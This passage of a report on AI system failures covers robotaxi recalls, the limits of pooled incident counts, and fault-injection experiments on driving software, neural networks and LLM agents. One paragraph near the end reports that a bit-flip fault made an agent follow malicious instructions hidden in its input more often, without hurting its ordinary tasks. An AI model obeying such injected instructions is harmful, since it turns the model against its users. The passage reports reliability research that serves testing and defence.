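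Future reports may be easier to compare. The California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template*, which follows regulations revised in December 2025, gives companies nine preset causes. "Software issue", "hardware issue" and "weather conditions" are separate, so a company can distinguish a broken radar from one blocked by snow. Companies must enter every cause that applies but do not have to rank them, a weakness the GMF labels share.

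### Recalls

The two best-known robotaxi recalls of 2025 both concerned software. Zoox, Amazon's self-driving unit, recalled 258 vehicles in March because they could brake hard without warning, according to OECD's *Zoox Recalls 258 Vehicles Over AI Braking Malfunction* (2025). Two motorcyclists had been injured when they ran into the back of Zoox vehicles. In May, Waymo recalled more than 1,200 robotaxis after collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. OECD's *Waymo Recalls Over 1,200 Robotaxis After AI Glitch Causes Collisions* mentions 16 reported incidents and no serious injuries. Both companies responded with software updates.

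These causes come from AI-generated summaries of press coverage, but they fit the companies' remedies, which were software updates and would not have repaired a broken part. Faulty parts also lead to recalls. Geely's recall over defective lidar chips was far larger than either of these two, although the cars were not robotaxis.

Recalls probably under-represent hardware failures in robotaxis. Every car in a fleet can run the same software, so one programming error affects them all and requires a recall. If a single camera fails, a mechanic can replace it at the depot, and no recall follows unless other cameras from the same batch have the same defect.

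The Zoox case also shows how strongly news-based counts depend on the wording of articles. The OECD's monitor automatically classifies each article as describing either an "incident", where harm occurred, or a "hazard", where it might have. It classed some articles about the Zoox recall as incidents because they mentioned the injured motorcyclists, but it classed Reuters' article on the same recall as a hazard because it found no report of actual harm.

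### Why the counts cannot be pooled

The sources count different things. An entry in the AI Incident Database is a harm or near-harm that somebody noticed, published and submitted. A disengagement interrupts a test drive, usually without harm. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites an average of one accident per 178 disengagements. A recall covers every vehicle that might have a defect, even if the defect never caused trouble.

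In a combined count of incidents from different sources, the source with the loosest reporting threshold would largely determine the total. Apple filed 5,982 disengagement reports in 2022, more than four times the number of entries in the AI Incident Database as of March 2026. That database gives 10,624 surgical reports the same weight as one security robot falling into a fountain. Some events would also count twice, since a robotaxi crash can appear in both a news report and a recall.

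Converting disengagements into expected accidents would not solve the problem. The ratio of one accident per 178 disengagements is an average over all causes, and a hardware failure may be more or less dangerous than a poor prediction. For example, a car that detects a dead sensor and immediately alerts its driver may be safer than one that makes a confident but wrong prediction about a cyclist.

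A failure rate also requires a measure of use. Researchers can divide surgical reports by the number of operations, and disengagements by miles driven. The AI Incident Database has no such measure, because nobody records how many hours the world's robots, cars and chatbots run without incident.

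## What happens when engineers introduce faults on purpose

In a fault-injection experiment, engineers introduce a fault on purpose, so they know what it is and can repeat the same run without it. If a simulated car hits a pedestrian only when the fault is present, the fault was a cause of the collision. Engineers can also keep the fault and change the design, which shows how much the design matters. Investigators cannot rerun a real crash with the broken part replaced, so they can only argue about what would have happened.

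A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Choose the component, such as a camera, the memory that holds a network's weights or the output that sets the throttle.
2. Choose the fault and its timing, such as losing one camera frame in ten, or flipping one bit at a particular moment.
3. Run the system without the fault. Engineers call this the golden run.
4. Repeat the run with the fault, keeping everything else the same.
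5. Compare the outcomes, then try other faults, moments and situations.

Isolating a fault's effect takes some care, because many AI systems behave slightly differently on each run. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) tested language models with random sampling switched off, so that the same prompt always gave the same answer. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) drove each simulated route 50 times without a fault to learn how much the results varied.

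### Flipped bits

Computers store numbers as bits, and a high-energy particle that strikes a chip can flip one of them. The effect depends heavily on which bit it is. A 32-bit floating-point number has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and for ordinary values it equals

(−1)^sign × (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127).

In 32-bit floating point, 0.5 is 1 × 2^−1, so its exponent field holds 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111110, or 254, and the number becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead adds 2^−24, about 6 × 10^−8.

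A neural network can usually tolerate the small error. Each value inside it is typically a weighted sum of many others, and a change of 6 × 10^−8 is far too small to affect which label scores highest. Later steps may also remove the error completely. One common step, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, and another, max-pooling, keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood. But a value of 10^38 is so much larger than the other terms in its sum that it determines the result. If that result is positive, ReLU passes it on and max-pooling selects it over the correct values nearby. The output then has little to do with the picture being classified.

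In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) simulated faults in a neural-network chip running four image-recognition networks. They injected 3,000 random faults into each type of latch (a small circuit that holds bits during a calculation), one per run, and mainly measured harm by whether the network's top-ranked label changed. In floating-point formats, only bit flips in the high-order exponent bits were likely to change the top label. In one network, AlexNet, ReLU and pooling removed about 84% of faults before they reached the last layer.

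The designer's choice of number format greatly affected how often a single flipped bit changed AlexNet's top label. In a 32-bit fixed-point format with 21 bits for the whole-number part, 7.19% of flips changed the label. With only 5 bits for that part, the rate was about 240 times lower, because a flipped bit could no longer produce as large a number.

The retrospective *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025) collected later estimates for image and driving networks. Between about 0.1% and 1.6% of injected faults reached the output, although the studies used different kinds of faults.

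Hardware faults can do little damage on average but still occasionally ruin a model. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials that flipped random bits in the weights of a small language model, OPT-125M. Most trials left the model close to normal, but 26 (5.2%) ruined its predictions. Each trial flipped many bits, but in some of the ruined models, one of those flips alone was enough to cause the failure.

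Huang and colleagues found a similar weak spot in larger language models that use 16-bit floating point. Without faults, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scored 84% on a set of yes-or-no questions. Flipping the top exponent bit of a value during the calculation cut its score to about 63%, while flipping any other bit left it at 80% or more. On a science test, adding ten worked examples to the prompt raised the model's accuracy under faults from 78.5% to 81.8% but barely changed its accuracy without faults.

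### From a wrong number to a wrong action

A wrong value inside a car's software does not necessarily cause an accident. Jha and colleagues tested two complete driving systems in simulators, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo. They counted it as a hazard when the car came within a metre of an obstacle ahead or left its lane.

Engineers first injected 2,400 random faults into the graphics processor running the DriveAV self-driving software. About 1.9% of them corrupted the commands to the steering, throttle or brakes, but none caused a hazard. Fresh sensor data arrived 7.5 times a second, so a correct command soon replaced a bad one. The software also combined readings from several sensors and smoothed sudden changes in its commands.

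Random single errors in the software's own outputs caused no hazards in either system. Jha and colleagues then built a statistical model of Apollo to predict when one error would leave the car with less room than it needed to stop. They used the model to select 561 errors, each at a specific moment, and 460 of them (82%) caused a hazard. These 460 occurred at only 68 of the 7,200 moments in the simulated drives, such as when the software first registered a pedestrian or when the car began to brake. An error that is almost always harmless can therefore be dangerous at a few moments, and random testing may miss all of them.

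Of the two driving systems, only Apollo was vulnerable to errors in lane classification. Jha and colleagues attributed the difference partly to a separate DriveAV network that looks for drivable space. But DriveAV drove on freeways and Apollo on city streets, so the routes may also explain some of it.

In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) tested driving software on a real embedded computer connected to a simulator. Flipped bits did the least harm in perception, more in planning and the most in control. Control is the last stage, so no later stage can correct a bad command before the car acts on it.

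AI agents, which use a language model to call tools and carry out tasks, can sometimes recover from a fault. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) compared 6,814 runs with and without faults. They flipped two bits in a single weight, because the error-correcting memory in modern graphics processors can repair a single flip. In some runs the model repeated one token until it reached its output limit, and no agent recovered from that.

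Malformed tool calls were less likely to end the task, because the agent could check the result and try again. Recovery rates varied by model. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family still completed the task in about a quarter of the faulty runs with such a call, but IBM's Granite 4.1 did so in only 3.3%.

### Missing, blinded and misaligned sensors

Sensor experiments show even larger differences. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, injected 16 types of camera fault and 8 types of lidar fault into Apollo, which combines both sensors. They ran 100 simulated scenarios per fault and repeated the whole experiment ten times. They counted a violation only if the same scenario had none without the fault. Violations included collisions, blocking other traffic, running a red light and failing to reach the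 destination.

Misaligning the camera caused an average of 0.6 violations per 100 scenarios, while misaligning the lidar caused 95. Apollo relied on lidar to measure distance, and the camera could not make up for a lidar that put objects in the wrong place. A broken camera lens caused 34 violations, and mist on the lens caused only 0.2. A reddish tint in the camera's image made Apollo classify green lights as red and stop at junctions, and a yellowish tint made it classify yellow lights as green and drive through.

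Tian and colleagues used a search algorithm that kept adjusting each fault to make it more harmful, so these numbers are not failure rates. Random settings produced fewer violations. Some of their faults, such as rain or glare, are really functional insufficiencies.

Detection models show the same dependence on lidar, though a less extreme one. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a model trained with one sensor's data randomly removed to prepare it for sensor loss. The model kept 85.2% of its normal object detection score without any cameras, but only 67.3% without lidar. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) adds a module for handling a missing or corrupted sensor to an existing detection model, BEVFusion. The modified model detected objects better under those faults, so the loss depended partly on the model's design.

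*UP-Fuse* (2026) compares how models perform when the camera and lidar are misaligned by up to 5 degrees. At 5 degrees, a model called IAL lost 8.3% of its score for identifying and outlining objects, and two other models did worse.

Timing faults can be just as serious. In the tests reported by Yuan and Kurdahi, a camera frame that arrived too late counted as lost. The table shows how often the car completed its manoeuvre as more frames were lost. The modular system has separate stages for perception, planning and control, while the end-to-end system uses one network to turn camera images directly into steering.

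| System | Manoeuvre | 1% of frames lost | 5% lost | 10% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Modular | Sharp turn | 100% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Modular | Overtaking | 97.1% | 73.8% | 54.6% |
| End-to-end | Sharp turn | 98.4% | 92.6% | 84.6% |

The manoeuvre affected the failure rate more than the choice of system did. When a tenth of its frames were missing, the modular system nearly always succeeded in following another vehicle but failed in almost half of its attempts to overtake.

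### How protections work, and how they fail

Redundancy gives a system a second source of information when the first one fails. MCAS had no second source because it relied on a single sensor. Two identical sensors can reveal a disagreement, and a third allows a majority vote. According to the retrospective by Li and colleagues, tripling the latches in a chip makes them about a million times less prone to faults but takes up 3.5 times the area.

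Redundancy fails when one cause disables every copy. In Tian and colleagues' tests, strong light overexposed the camera and saturated the lidar at the same time, and violations rose significantly. Repeated calculations can also share a weakness. Huang and colleagues had a language model generate the first token of its answer twice and start again if the two tokens differed. This caught 82% of harmful faults and added 3.4% to the time before the first token appeared. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the stored context that both calculations used, so both gave the same wrong token.

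Plausibility checks reject values that make no sense. Li and colleagues recorded the normal range of values in each layer of a network, added a 10% margin and flagged anything outside it. A value of 10^38 would fail this check. The method caught 92.5% of the faults that would have changed the network's answer. It missed the rest because a wrong value can still lie within the normal range.

Language-model agents have the same problem. Rubey and colleagues found faulty agents that wrote fluently and made valid tool calls but used the wrong number or changed the wrong transaction. They took one fault that had made an agent obey a malicious instruction hidden in its input and tested the damaged model on the full set of tasks. Such attacks succeeded 43% of the time, up from 31% without the fault, while the agent completed its ordinary tasks about as often as before. Checking only for garbled output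 would have missed this fault.

When a system cannot correct a fault, it can limit the harm by stopping safely. To do this, it must detect the problem, have enough room to stop and choose a safe place. Jha and colleagues define the safety margin as the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, minus the distance it needs to stop. In one of their examples, a car was travelling at 33.5 metres per second when another vehicle cut in and reduced the margin from 20 metres to 2. A fault then increased the throttle, and even hard braking could not prevent a crash. At that speed, braking 0.06 seconds late adds 2 metres to the stopping distance.

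Stopping can also cause harm, as it did when Cruise's stalled cars blocked traffic in San Francisco. The experiments provide little evidence on how well safe stops work. In Jha and colleagues' tests on DriveAV, 7.35% of the processor faults made the driving software crash or freeze. The researchers expected backup systems to take over in such cases but did not test any.

### Limits of simulated faults

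A simulated fault may not behave like a real one. Tian and colleagues checked this by recreating some of their simulated violations on a real self-driving vehicle. They covered part of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, moved the lidar and shone a bright torch at both sensors. On average, the share of selected violations that recurred ranged from 60% with the covered lens to 92% with the strong light. This is good support for the simulations, but the team had chosen faults already known to cause many violations and used cardboard boxes in place of other road users.

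Chip experiments involve similar simplifications. In 2017, Li and colleagues did not have the circuit designs of the chips they studied, so they matched lines of simulator code to hardware components and corrupted the values there. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) describes a more detailed method of injecting faults into individual storage elements of a simulated circuit. This method still leaves out wear, heat and poor connections unless engineers model them separately.

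These experiments also don't show how often faults occur in use. The rate of harm depends on how often the fault happens, how likely it is to reach the system's output and how likely the situation is to make a bad output dangerous. Fault injection measures the second well and can explore the third, but the first has to come from another source. To estimate failure rates for their simulated chip, Li and colleagues used another team's measurements from an older generation of chips, projected them onto a newer one and corrected a mistake they had found in the original paper.
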